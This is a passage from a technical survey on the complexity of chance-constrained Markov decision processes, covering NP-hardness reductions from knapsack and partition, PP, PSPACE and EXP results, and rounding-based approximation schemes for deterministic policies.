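- The first step offers no choice. With probability $\delta$ the process moves to a state called "lost", where it incurs a cost of $B+1$ and earns nothing. Otherwise it moves to the state for item 1.
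- In the state for item $i$, the decision-maker can take the item, which earns $v_i$ and costs $w_i$, or leave it, which earns and costs nothing. The process then moves to the next item.
- The budget is $B$, and the total cost may exceed it with probability at most $\delta$.

The lost runs always exceed the budget, and they use up the whole allowance of $\delta$. All other runs must therefore stay within budget, so the items taken must fit in the knapsack. The best expected reward is $1-\delta$ times the best knapsack value. The MDP has $n+2$ states and $n+1$ steps, and its costs and rewards are the item weights and values. Constructing it takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for chance-constrained MDPs would also solve the knapsack problem in polynomial time.

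As an example, take a capacity of 8 and three items whose weights and values are (3, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 7).

| Items taken | Weight | Value | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 9 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 11 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 12 | no |
| all | 12 | 16 | no |

The best selection is items 1 and 3, with a total value of 11. At $\delta = 0.1$, the best policy takes these two items in every run that is not lost and earns $0.9 \cdot 11 = 9.9$.

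Randomising does not help here. Suppose a policy selects items 2 and 3 with probability $p > 0$ whenever the run is not lost. Its violation probability is then $0.1 + 0.9p$, which exceeds the limit however small $p$ is. Every selection a feasible policy makes must therefore fit. Each such selection is worth at most 11, so any average of them is too. The same argument applies to Markov, history-dependent and mixed policies, so the reduction proves hardness for all three.

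The problem is still hard without the lost runs, which serve to simplify the argument. Without them, the best policy at $\delta = 0.1$ takes every item in 10% of runs and items 1 and 3 in the rest, for a reward of $0.1 \cdot 16 + 0.9 \cdot 11 = 11.5$. No policy earns more, since a run over budget earns at most 16 and any other run at most 11. Computing this reward therefore also gives the knapsack value, $(11.5 - 1.6)/0.9 = 11$.

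McMahan and Zhu use the same idea for a budget that must hold with probability one. Their version needs only one state and two actions, with a time step for each item. All costs and rewards are fixed whole numbers. Since randomising is unnecessary under such a budget, the reduction also applies to randomised policies.

### Xu and Mannor's reduction and the encoding of probabilities

In the knapsack MDP, a feasible policy is easy to find, because taking nothing keeps a run within budget unless the run is lost, but finding the best feasible policy is hard. Xu and Mannor ask the more basic question of whether any policy reaches a total reward of at least $V$ with probability at least $\alpha$. If this question is NP-hard, it is hard even to tell whether a chance constraint can be satisfied.

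Their reduction also has one state per item, but an item's weight becomes a risk. Leaving item $i$ earns nothing and has no risk. Taking it earns $v_i$, and the run survives with probability $2^{-w_i}$. Otherwise the process enters a bad state with a penalty so large that the run misses its target. The probability of surviving every chosen item is the product of these probabilities, $2^{-W}$, where $W$ is the total weight of the chosen items. With $\alpha = 2^{-B}$, a policy succeeds often enough exactly when its items are worth at least $V$ and weigh at most $B$. In the example, $\alpha = 2^{-8} = 1/256$. Taking items 1 and 3 gives a survival probability of $2^{-3}\cdot 2^{-5} = 1/256$, which is just enough, while taking items 2 and 3 gives only $1/512$.

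This reduction proves NP-hardness only if the MDP can be written down in polynomial time, which depends on how its probabilities are written. As an ordinary binary fraction, $2^{-w}$ takes about $w$ digits, whereas the weight $w$ itself takes about $\log_2 w$. For example, a weight of 1,000,000 takes 20 binary digits, but the denominator of $1/2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ takes 1,000,001. The MDP can therefore be exponentially longer than the knapsack problem it came from, and an algorithm that is fast relative to the length of the MDP need not be fast for the knapsack problem. Restricting the reduction to small weights does not help, because dynamic programming solves knapsack problems with small weights in polynomial time.

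So the proof as printed does not establish NP-hardness when probabilities are ordinary binary fractions. It works only if the input format allows $2^{-w}$ as an exponent, as in floating-point notation, and Xu and Mannor do not discuss the format. Their theorem is still true, however, and a small change repairs the proof. Let $\Sigma$ be the total weight of all items and $M = \Sigma^2$, and let taking item $i$ fail with probability $w_i/M$ instead of $1-2^{-w_i}$. A selection $I$ of weight $w(I)$ then survives with a probability between two close bounds:

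$$1 - \frac{w(I)}{M} \;\le\; \prod_{i\in I}\Big(1-\frac{w_i}{M}\Big) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{w(I)}{M} + \frac{w(I)^2}{2M^2} \;\le\; 1-\frac{w(I)-\tfrac12}{M}.$$

We set $\alpha = 1 - B/M$. A selection that fits survives with probability at least $\alpha$. A selection that does not fit weighs at least $B+1$, so it survives with probability at most $1-(B+\tfrac12)/M$, which is below $\alpha$. Since $M$ has at most twice as many digits as $\Sigma$, the reduction is now polynomial.

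In the example, $\Sigma = 12$, $M = 144$ and $\alpha = 136/144 \approx 0.9444$. Items 1 and 3 survive with probability 0.9452, and items 2 and 3 with probability 0.9385. The margins are narrow, but all the numbers are short to write down. Xu and Mannor prove that randomising cannot raise the highest probability of success, so the repaired reduction also covers randomised policies.

Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a feasible policy when one exists, unless P = NP (every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm). The same limit applies to approximation algorithms that must return a feasible policy, even if that policy may earn far less than the optimal reward. Polynomial-time algorithms with proven guarantees must either allow some overrun or handle only a restricted class of problems.

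### Evaluating a fixed policy

A proposed solution to an NP problem is easy to check, for example by adding up the weights in a knapsack, but a proposed policy for a chance-constrained MDP can be much harder to check, even when the model is fully known.

Consider the knapsack MDP without the lost runs, and a policy that tosses a fair coin for each item. All $2^n$ selections are then equally likely, so the probability of staying within budget is

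$$\frac{\text{number of selections with total weight at most } B}{2^n}.$$

In the example, the probability is 6/8 because six of the eight selections fit. With 60 items there are about $10^{18}$ selections, and computing the probability exactly is equivalent to counting those that fit. The policy is very simple and there is nothing to optimise, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of different totals that the run can reach.

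*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a general survey of chance-constrained optimisation by Geng and Xie (2019), distinguishes the difficulty of evaluating a candidate's violation probability from that of finding the best candidate. In the knapsack MDP, either difficulty can occur without the other. If a policy always selects the same items, evaluating it takes one addition per item, but finding the best selection is NP-hard. Under the coin-tossing policy, there is nothing to choose, but the violation probability is hard to evaluate.

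Simulation avoids part of the evaluation problem. About 18,500 simulated runs are enough to estimate a violation probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many steps or states the process has. Geng and Xie's remark that simulation can suffer from high dimension therefore applies to the computation each run needs, not to the number of runs. But simulation cannot distinguish a violation probability of exactly 5% from one that is above 5% by one part in a billion. This matters because an optimal policy's violation probability is often exactly the limit $\delta$, so someone who can only simulate needs to leave a margin below $\delta$.

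### The exact complexity of staying on budget

Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, determine how hard these questions are when costs are non-negative integers written in binary and probabilities are fractions of binary integers. Their process runs until it reaches a target state, which it does with probability one under every policy. They ask whether some policy makes the total cost satisfy a given condition with probability at least $\tau$. If the condition is that the total is at most $B$, and $\tau = 1-\delta$, the question is whether a cost-budget chance constraint is feasible. The condition can also combine several inequalities, such as "at most 10, or between 20 and 30".

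A process is acyclic if it can never return to a state it has left. An MDP with a finite horizon and a separate description of each step is acyclic once the step is included in the state. A process that retries until it succeeds has cycles. A Markov chain has only one action in each state, so the problem is to evaluate a fixed policy.

| | Markov chain | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
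| With cycles | in PSPACE and PosSLP-hard | EXP-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

A problem is in PP if some polynomial-time randomized algorithm answers "yes" in at least half of its runs when "yes" is correct, and in fewer than half otherwise. For $\tau = 1/2$, one such algorithm simulates an acyclic chain once and answers "yes" if the run stays within budget. This is impractical because the probability of a "yes" may be just above or just below one half, and telling these apart can take infeasibly many runs. PP contains NP and is probably much larger. The problem is hard even with a single budget, and the proof reduces from the question of whether at least $K$ selections of given numbers have a sum of at most $B$.

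PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For an acyclic MDP, an algorithm can compute the highest probability of staying within budget recursively, exploring one possible course of events at a time. It stores only the current branch and recomputes other values when it needs them instead of keeping them in a table. This saves memory but may take time exponential in the number of steps.

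Haase and Kiefer's proof that acyclic MDPs are PSPACE-hard starts from a game in which two players, Odd and Even, take turns going through a list of numbers. On each turn, the player either adds the current number to a shared sum or skips it. Odd wins if the final sum is exactly $T$, and deciding whether Odd can force a win is PSPACE-complete. The proof then replaces Even's choices with coin flips. Odd can force a win in the original game exactly when some policy reaches $T$ with probability one against the coin, because the coin produces every possible sequence of Even's choices with positive probability.

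A budget rules out only totals that are too large, so Odd could satisfy it by always skipping. Haase and Kiefer therefore reward higher totals within the budget. Whenever the process incurs a cost $k$, it ends immediately with probability $k/M$, where $M$ is very large, and the run succeeds if its total is still within budget. A run that never ends early incurs a final cost of $B+1$ and fails. The probability of success is therefore roughly the total cost divided by $M$, provided that the total stays within $B$. The best strategy is to aim for a total of exactly $B$, just as Odd aims for exactly $T$. For technical reasons, they also add a constant to every cost. As in the repaired knapsack reduction, probabilities proportional to cost represent large numbers without long fractions.

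The result also suggests that a policy sometimes has to take the running total into account. If a policy that ignored it were always good enough, an algorithm could guess the action for each state and then check the resulting chain with a single PP query. Haase and Kiefer point out that PSPACE would then equal a class that most researchers believe is smaller.

For chains with cycles, the known upper and lower complexity bounds do not match. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, gives a positive number. The numbers can grow very quickly, since squaring 2 thirty times gives a number with more than 323 million decimal digits. A short chain with cycles can encode comparisons between such numbers in its probabilities. The proof of PosSLP-hardness relies on this encoding and uses a condition with several inequalities.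 For a single budget, PP-hardness carries over from acyclic chains.

EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time $2^{p(n)}$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $p$ is a polynomial. An EXP-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Almost all researchers believe the same of NP-complete, PP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but no one has proved it. Haase and Kiefer's proof of EXP-hardness for MDPs with cycles covers only the case where the condition may combine inequalities. They leave open whether the problem with a single budget is as hard, and it might even be in PSPACE.

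### The allowed probability and the smallest budget

A strict limit is no easier than a loose one in the worst case. Haase and Kiefer convert any required probability to 1/2 by adding a random event at the start. For instance, to turn a requirement of 90% into one of 50%, they let the process fail immediately with probability 4/9 and continue normally with probability 5/9. Since $\tfrac59 \cdot 0.9 = 0.5$, a policy meets the new requirement exactly when it meets the old one. The same method can raise a requirement from 50% to 99% by letting the process succeed immediately with probability 0.98.

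When a single budget must hold with certainty, the recursion for the smallest sufficient budget, $m_h(s)$, checks feasibility in polynomial time. Finding the best policy is still NP-hard, as McMahan and Zhu show by a reduction from knapsack. When $\delta$ is strictly between 0 and 1, even checking feasibility is PSPACE-complete.

A planner often wants to know the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. Haase and Kiefer show that finding it is essentially as hard as checking one budget, because binary search gives the answer. If 50 steps cost at most 1,000 each, 16 feasibility checks are enough to find the answer among the whole numbers from 0 to 50,000. Processes with cycles have no such obvious upper limit, so Haase and Kiefer derive one. This limit can be exponentially large, but its number of digits is polynomial, so the number of checks is too.

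### Several constraints

With one budget and no randomness, checking feasibility only requires finding the policy that uses the least of the budget. With two budgets, it is NP-hard even without randomness. McMahan and Zhu prove this by a reduction from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. There is one step for each number, and at that step the decision-maker must charge the number to either the first budget or the second. Each budget is half of the total, so both hold only if the two groups have equal sums. For the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6, each budget is 9, and the policy that charges 3 and 6 to one budget and 4 and 5 to the other is feasible. For 3, 4 and 5, each budget is 6 and no policy is feasible.

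As with a single chance constraint, this makes approximation hard, because any algorithm that guarantees a feasible policy would solve the partition problem. McMahan and Zhu's budgets must hold with certainty, but adding a random event that exceeds both budgets with probability $\delta$ extends the result to two chance constraints that each allow a violation probability of $\delta$.

A table of running totals still solves problems with two budgets if the costs are small, but problems with many budgets can be hard even when the costs are small. Suppose that some pairs of items are incompatible, and that each such pair has its own budget of 1, which selecting either item uses up. Finding the largest selection that stays within every budget is then the independent set problem, which is NP-hard even though every cost is 0 or 1.

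The number of constraints matters for safe sets as well. If one limit covers entry into any of several forbidden regions, their union is a single forbidden set and one flag is enough. If each region has its own $\delta$, the state needs a separate flag for each, and $k$ flags have up to $2^k$ combinations. The linear program stays manageable for two or three regions but can become impractical for twenty. Randour, Raskin and Sankur study such problems as "percentile queries", in which a single policy must meet a separate probability limit for each of several quantities.

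A problem can be NP-hard even when its limit has no abrupt threshold. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) that maximising the average reward under a limit on its variance is NP-hard. The variance changes smoothly with the total reward of a run, but like a violation probability, it depends on which rewards occur together in the same run.

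### Deterministic policies

The linear programs for expected-cost and safe-set constraints may return a policy that randomises. Some users cannot accept this, for example because an operator may need to justify each decision or a vehicle may need to behave predictably. Khonji (2023) reports in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* that both types of problem are NP-hard when policies must be deterministic, even over two steps.

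A small example shows why. A random first step leads to one of three states with equal probability, and each state corresponds to one of the three knapsack items. In state $i$, a cautious action is safe and earns nothing, while a risky action earns the item's value $v_i$ and leads to a forbidden state with probability $w_i/100$, where $w_i$ is the item's weight. If a policy takes the risky action in some of the states, its violation probability is the total weight of their items divided by 300, and its reward is their total value divided by 3. A limit of $\delta = 7/300$ therefore acts as a capacity of 7. The best deterministic policy is risky in states 1 and 2 and earns $9/3 = 3$. A randomised policy can use the capacity exactly and earn about 3.22 by being risky in state 3 and, with probability 2/3, also in state 1. Randomising allows fractions of items, and the knapsack problem with fractions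 is easy to solve by taking the items with the most value per unit of weight until the capacity runs out.

The flag does not help a deterministic policy here, because the policy makes only one decision and no violation can happen before it. If the three risky actions have costs $w_i$ instead of risks, the same construction proves that the problem with an expected-cost limit is also hard.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, writes that finding even one feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard when there is a single chance constraint, and that chance constraints are provably inapproximable. This is right for cost budgets but too broad for safe sets. In a safe-set problem, backward induction finds a deterministic policy with the lowest possible violation probability, and the problem is feasible if and only if that policy meets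 the limit. A designer can therefore start from a feasible policy whenever one exists and improve it, although finding the feasible deterministic policy with the highest reward is NP-hard.

### Partial observation

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), unlike the cases so far, the decision-maker gets only indirect signals of the current state, such as noisy sensor readings. The problem is then hard even without a constraint and even with small numbers.

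The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of yes-or-no variables makes all $m$ clauses of a logical formula true, where a clause is true if at least one of its conditions on the variables holds. This problem is NP-complete, and it can be written as a decision process with partial observation. The process first picks a clause at random without revealing it. The decision-maker then sets the variables one after another, and the run succeeds if the chosen clause is true. Since the decision-maker cannot adapt to the choice, success is certain only if a single assignment makes every clause true. If failure means entering a forbidden state, then checking whether any policy satisfies even a safe-set constraint is NP-hard under partial observation. The largest number in this example is $m$, so the problem remains NP-hard when its numbers are small, and no pseudo-polynomial algorithm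 exists for it unless P = NP.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves the stronger statement that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward for policies that depend on the current observation and time step. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) notes that finding the best policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when policies may use the whole history of observations. According to Khonji, existing methods for chance-constrained POMDPs enumerate possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon.

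Restricting a fully observed MDP to Markov policies has a similar effect, because the decision-maker then acts without knowing the running total, which is part of the augmented state. Allowing the policy to depend on the total can therefore make the problem easier to solve as well as raise the reward.

### What the worst case leaves open

NP-hardness describes only the worst case. With a single budget and a finite horizon, a case is hard only if the running total can take very many different values, and two simple counts show whether it can.

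If costs are non-negative whole numbers, the budget limits how many different totals must be tracked, so a budget of a few thousand is no obstacle, whatever the complexity class of the general problem. The number of possible courses of events also limits the number of totals. Ten items have at most 1,024 different total weights, even if each weight has 30 digits. The knapsack reduction is a practical concern only when both limits are too large to be useful, as with 60 items and 30-digit weights.

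Hard instances also tend to be sensitive to small changes. Reducing the capacity in the three-item example from 8 to 7 lowers the best value from 11 to 9. McMahan and Zhu remark that worst-case analysis may therefore be too pessimistic, and suggest studying average instances or instances whose costs have small random disturbances. In practice, exceeding a budget by one unit is rarely a disaster, and algorithms with proven guarantees can exploit a small tolerance. Haase and Kiefer mention a method that finds the smallest sufficient budget by solving a series of linear programs. Its developers report satisfying experimental results, although its worst-case running time is exponential.

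The complexity results concern computing time. All the reductions start from a fully known model, so more data cannot remove the difficulty. Lu and Yi prove that a moderate number of samples is enough to learn a good policy for a chance-constrained MDP, but they assume access to a solver for the planning problem and do not claim that the solver runs in polynomial time.

### The results side by side

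In the table, "binary" means the input length counts only the digits of each number, and "small" means the costs themselves are at most polynomial in the size of the MDP. The horizon is finite except where the process has cycles.

| Constraint | Number of constraints | Policies | Numbers | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected cost | any | randomised | binary | polynomial | McMahan |
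| expected cost | one | deterministic | binary | NP-hard, even over two steps | Khonji |
| safe set | one | randomised, with the flag in the state | binary | polynomial | Schmid and colleagues |
| safe set | one | deterministic | binary | NP-hard, even over two steps | Khonji |
| cost budget | one | randomised, with the running total in the state | small | polynomial | Xu and Mannor |
| cost budget | one | a fixed Markov policy, to evaluate | binary | PP-complete | Haase and Kiefer |
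| cost budget | one | any | binary | PSPACE-complete to check feasibility | Haase and Kiefer |
| cost budget, with certainty | one | any | binary | NP-hard to find the best policy | McMahan and Zhu |
| cost budget, with certainty | two | any | binary | NP-hard to find a feasible policy | McMahan and Zhu |
| combined inequalities on the total cost, process with cycles | one | any | binary | EXP-complete | Haase and Kiefer |
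| none, but partial observation | none | based on current observation and step | binary | NP-hard to approximate | *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* |
| none, but partial observation | none | history-dependent | binary | PSPACE-complete | *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* |

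## Approximation algorithms with proven guarantees

A cost budget is hard to handle exactly only when the running total can take very many values, so a natural remedy is to round the total. This keeps the table of totals short, however many digits the costs have, and the error it causes has a simple bound.

### Rounding the running total

Suppose a designer can accept an error of $\epsilon$ in the total cost over $H$ steps. The designer rounds each cost to a neighbouring multiple of $\epsilon/H$ and applies the exact method to the rounded costs. Each cost is then off by less than $\epsilon/H$, so the total is off by less than $\epsilon$.

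For a budget $B$, the table has about $BH/\epsilon$ totals. Costs recorded to the cent have 500,001 possible totals from zero to a budget of €5,000. With 50 steps and an accepted error of €50, the grid width is €1 and only 5,001 totals remain. An accepted error of 1% of the budget always gives this count for 50 steps, however many digits the costs have. A longer horizon needs a finer grid, so 1,000 steps with the same 1% error give 100,001 totals.

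Xu and Mannor use rounding to maximise the probability that the total reward $R$ reaches a target $V$. Let $\tilde R$ be the total after rounding every reward down, so that $R-\epsilon < \tilde R \le R$, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy with the highest probability of $\tilde R \ge V$. Then, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\tilde\pi}(R\ge V)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits^{\tilde\pi}(\tilde R\ge V)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(\tilde R\ge V)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(R\ge V+\epsilon).$$

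The first inequality holds because $R$ is at least $\tilde R$, and the second because $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy for the rounded rewards. The third holds because every run with $R \ge V+\epsilon$ has $\tilde R > V$. The computed policy is therefore at least as likely to reach $V$ as any policy is to reach $V+\epsilon$.

This guarantee does not bound how far the result is from the best probability of reaching $V$ itself, which may be much higher. In the machine-replacement experiment, the best policy keeps the total cost to at most 8 in 74.4% of runs and to at most 9 in all runs. With an error of 1, the guarantee for a budget of 9 is only 74.4%. Such jumps are a property of the problem. McMahan and Zhu prove that when the budget must hold with certainty, the best reward is a discontinuous function of the costs and the budget.

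### Rounding up or down

When reward is the objective and the budget is a constraint, the direction of rounding determines whether the error affects the reward or the budget. The earlier knapsack example has a capacity of 8 and three items with weights and values (3, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 7). At $\delta = 0.1$, the best policy takes all three items in 10% of runs and the best selection that fits in the other 90%. The table shows the effect of rounding the weights to multiples of 2.

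| Rounding | Weights used | Items taken in 90% of runs | Average reward | Probability of a total above 8 | Probability of a total above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 4, 5 | 1 and 3 | 11.5 | 10% | 10% |
| up | 4, 4, 6 | 1 and 2 | 9.7 | 10% | 10% |
| down | 2, 4, 4 | 2 and 3 | 12.4 | 100% | 10% |

Rounding up makes items 1 and 3 appear to weigh 10 together, so the method rejects them even though they fit within the budget. The policy it finds still satisfies the original constraint. Rounding down makes items 2 and 3, which together weigh 9, appear to weigh 8, so the method selects them. The resulting policy earns a higher reward than any feasible policy can, but it exceeds the budget in every run.

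Let $C$ be the true total cost and $\tilde C$ the total after costs are rounded up, so that $C \le \tilde C < C + \epsilon$. Any policy that satisfies the rounded constraint also satisfies the original one, and the policies that satisfy the rounded constraint include all those that meet the original constraint with a budget of $B-\epsilon$. Any policy the method finds therefore earns at least as much as the best policy for the smaller budget. If no policy is feasible for that budget, the method may find none, even when the original problem has a solution.

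With costs rounded down, $C-\epsilon < \tilde C \le C$. Every feasible policy remains available, so the result earns at least the best feasible reward, and

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{h} c_h(s_h,a_h) > B+\epsilon\Big)\le\delta.$$

This guarantee limits how often the cost exceeds the enlarged budget, but not how often it falls between $B$ and $B+\epsilon$, which happens in 90% of runs in the example. Rounding down is therefore suitable when the budget is approximate, but rounding up is better when the budget is a real limit, such as the capacity of a fuel tank.

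McMahan and Zhu round costs down when the budget must hold with certainty. The resulting policy can exceed the budget, but by no more than either a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of the budget. They note that the method can be changed so that the policy never exceeds the budget, with a weaker guarantee on the reward.

Both methods run in polynomial time if $\epsilon$ is not too small relative to the largest cost. With randomised policies, the linear program on rounded totals already gives a polynomial-time approximation, also for two or three budgets. McMahan (2025) overlooks this in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which states that chance constraints had lacked any polynomial-time algorithm, even an approximate one, for more than a decade. The linear program does not cover deterministic policies, which is where McMahan's algorithm adds most.

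### Passing a risk allowance forward

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a vehicle as a typical application. The vehicle must make deterministic decisions, never run out of fuel, keep its expected CO2 emissions within a limit, and satisfy a chance constraint on wear and tear.

The algorithm keeps the running total in the state and charges 1 at the last step if the total exceeds $B$, so the chance constraint becomes a limit on the expected charge. For budgets that apply at every step, McMahan charges 1 at each step over budget. This measures how long a run stays over budget, so a run that exceeds it at the first of 50 steps and never recovers is charged 50 times. Using a flag to record the first overrun, and charging only for that one, corrects the error.

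A deterministic policy cannot use the linear program, and plain backward induction fails because it does not know how much of $\delta$ the other branches will use. McMahan's solution is to add an artificial budget $b$ to the state. It is the violation probability that the policy may still incur from this point on, and it starts at $\delta$. At each step the policy chooses an action $a$ and also an allowance $b'_{s'}$ for every possible next state $s'$. If $d_h(s,a)$ is the charge at this step, the backward recursion, or Bellman update, is

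$$V_h(s,b)=\max_{a,\,b'}\ \Big[r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s',b'_{s'})\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad d_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,b'_{s'}\le b.$$

Here $s$ includes the running total. After the last step, the value is 0 if the remaining allowance is at least 0, and $-\infty$ otherwise. This formulation covers every deterministic policy, because each one corresponds to giving every next state an allowance equal to the policy's violation probability from that state.

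The earlier example with three equally likely random states shows why each update is a knapsack problem. The risky actions in the three states cause a violation with probabilities 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. With $\delta = 7/300$, the states' allowances may add up to at most 0.07, and a risky action is available only if its state's allowance is at least the action's violation probability. Choosing the allowances therefore amounts to filling a knapsack of capacity 7 with items of weight 3, 4 and 5. The best allowances are 0.03, 0.04 and 0, which give an average reward of 3.

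McMahan solves the update by dynamic programming over the next states. The algorithm takes them one at a time and records the best reward for each total allowance allocated so far. The number of different totals can double with each next state, so the algorithm rounds each total up to a multiple of a small width $\ell$ after every step. It also restricts the artificial budgets to multiples of $\ell$. Because rounding up could exclude feasible policies, the final comparison with $b$ allows a slack of $\ell(S+1)$, where $S$ is the number of states.

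This slack can add up to $\ell(S+1)H$ over the whole run, and rounding the initial $\delta$ adds at most $\ell$. Setting

$$\ell=\frac{\epsilon}{1+(S+1)H}$$

therefore keeps the total error within $\epsilon$. Every feasible policy survives the rounding, so the result earns at least as much as the best of them.

### What the guarantee promises

McMahan calls an algorithm with errors in both reward and constraint "bicriteria". This one has no error in the reward. If $V^*$ is the best reward of a feasible deterministic policy, the returned policy earns at least $V^*$ and satisfies

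$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{h} c_h(s_h,a_h) > B+\epsilon\Big)\le\delta+\epsilon.$$

The overrun thus has two parts, an error in cost from rounding the running total and an error in probability from rounding the artificial budgets. Since the first is an amount of money or fuel and the second is a probability, a user would normally choose a different $\epsilon$ for each. An exact table of totals removes the error in cost, but the running time then depends on the number of totals again.

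If the algorithm reports that no policy is feasible, the report is correct. The original problem may still be infeasible when the algorithm returns a policy, because that policy may satisfy only the relaxed constraint. A user who needs to satisfy the original constraint can run the algorithm with $B-\epsilon$ and $\delta-\epsilon$. Any policy it returns then satisfies the original limits and earns at least as much as the best policy that satisfies the stricter ones, if one exists.

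The error in probability must also be small relative to $\delta$. An error of $\epsilon = 0.01$ matters little when $\delta$ is 0.2, but it allows eleven times the intended risk when $\delta$ is 0.001.

### Why the overruns are hard to avoid

McMahan describes the guarantee as the best possible unless P = NP, which the knapsack problem illustrates. A deterministic policy for this problem always takes the same items, so its violation probability is either 0 or 1, and raising the limit from $\delta$ to $\delta+\epsilon$ does not help. An algorithm that matched the best reward without an error in cost would therefore solve the knapsack problem exactly.

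The example with three random states shows the same for the error in probability. Suppose that a violation there means a cost far above the budget, so a slightly larger budget changes nothing. An algorithm that matched the best reward and kept the violation probability within $\delta$ would again solve a knapsack problem. Allowing an error of $\epsilon = 0.007$ raises the limit from 2.33% to 3.03%, so the algorithm may return the policy that is risky in states 2 and 3. This policy earns 4 instead of 3 and exceeds the budget in 3% of runs.

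The running time must also grow with the size of the costs relative to $\epsilon$. If the costs and the budget are whole numbers and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, any total over the budget exceeds it by at least 1, so allowing an overrun of $\epsilon$ has no effect. An algorithm whose running time did not depend on the size of the costs could therefore solve hard problems exactly.

The number of constraints must also stay fixed. McMahan proves that if it grows polynomially with the problem's size, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of feasibility is NP-hard, whatever the reward.

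These arguments cover the general problem with deterministic policies and no loss of reward. Changing one of these conditions can allow better guarantees. Randomised policies need no error in probability, as the linear program on rounded totals shows, and accepting a small loss of reward can also remove the need for this error with deterministic policies.

### What polynomial time means here

For one constraint with costs between 0 and 1, McMahan's bound on the running time is proportional to

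$$\frac{H^7S^6A}{\epsilon^3}.$$

With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about $5\times10^{21}$ operations, ignoring the constant factor. A computer that performs a billion operations per second would need more than 100,000 years. The linear program for randomised policies has 800 variables in the same case. For a chance constraint, $S$ must also include a copy of each state for each running total of cost. If costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$, there are about $H^2c_{\max}/\epsilon$ such totals.

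The bound is pessimistic, since most states have only a few possible successors, but each additional constraint multiplies it by another $H^6S^4/\epsilon^3$. The result establishes what is possible in principle but does not yet offer a routine method for high accuracy.

McMahan compared the algorithm on knapsack problems with a standard approximation scheme and with a learned version of the algorithm, in which a parametrised function chooses the allowances. All three found selections of high value. The learned version was the fastest and broke the budget most, while the standard scheme was the slowest and never broke it. McMahan's algorithm came between them in speed and almost always kept to the budget. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. The test also avoids the part of the algorithm that takes the most computation, because each action in a knapsack problem has only one possible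 next state and the budget never has to be divided among several.

An extension to continuous states covers expected-cost limits and budgets that must hold with certainty. It does not cover chance constraints because it requires costs that change gradually with the state, and the cost assigned to exceeding a budget jumps from 0 to 1.

### Putting the error in the reward instead

McMahan's 2024 scheme for deterministic policies also passes a quantity forward, in this case a demand for reward. In the state $(s,v)$, the policy must still earn at least $v$. It chooses an action and a demand for each possible next state so that the action's reward plus the probability-weighted average of these demands is at least $v$, and it does so at the lowest possible cost. The designer then picks the highest initial demand whose cost is within the limit. Since the algorithm rounds only the demands, the error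 affects only the reward, and the returned policy satisfies the constraint exactly.

The scheme handles a single constraint, which can be a limit on expected cost, a budget that the final total must meet with certainty, or a budget that must hold with certainty at every step. It cannot handle two constraints, because the policy with the lowest fuel use may not be the one with the lowest emissions, so the algorithm has no single cost to minimise. The 2025 algorithm avoids this by giving each constraint its own artificial budget.

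The 2024 paper excludes chance constraints, but the scheme can handle them if the state includes more information. Adding a flag that records whether the process has left the safe set turns a safe-set chance constraint into a limit on expected cost, so the scheme finds a deterministic policy that is feasible and nearly optimal. Adding the running total cost to the state does the same for a chance constraint on a cost budget. If there are too many possible totals, rounding costs down first reduces their number. This introduces an error in cost and a small loss of reward, but no error in probability.

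### Local transitions

Khonji earlier developed a similar scheme for safe-set constraints and expected-cost limits. His policies depend only on the state and the time step, whereas McMahan's may prescribe different actions in the same state, depending on the demand or allowance they carry. A policy without this memory is easier to carry out and explain but harder to compute, because two states that lead to the same next state may pass different demands to it, and the policy can prescribe only one action there.

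Khonji therefore assumes local transitions. Two states at the same time step are connected if both can lead to the same final state. Transitions are local if each state is connected to at most a fixed number of others, however large the problem. When that number is 0, the possible courses of events form a tree and no conflict can arise.

For each state and each level of reward, the algorithm computes the lowest risk at which a policy can still earn that much. It rounds rewards down to a grid that depends on the number of steps left. With $j$ steps left, the grid width is

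$$\frac{\epsilon\,U_{\max}}{j(\ln H+1)},$$

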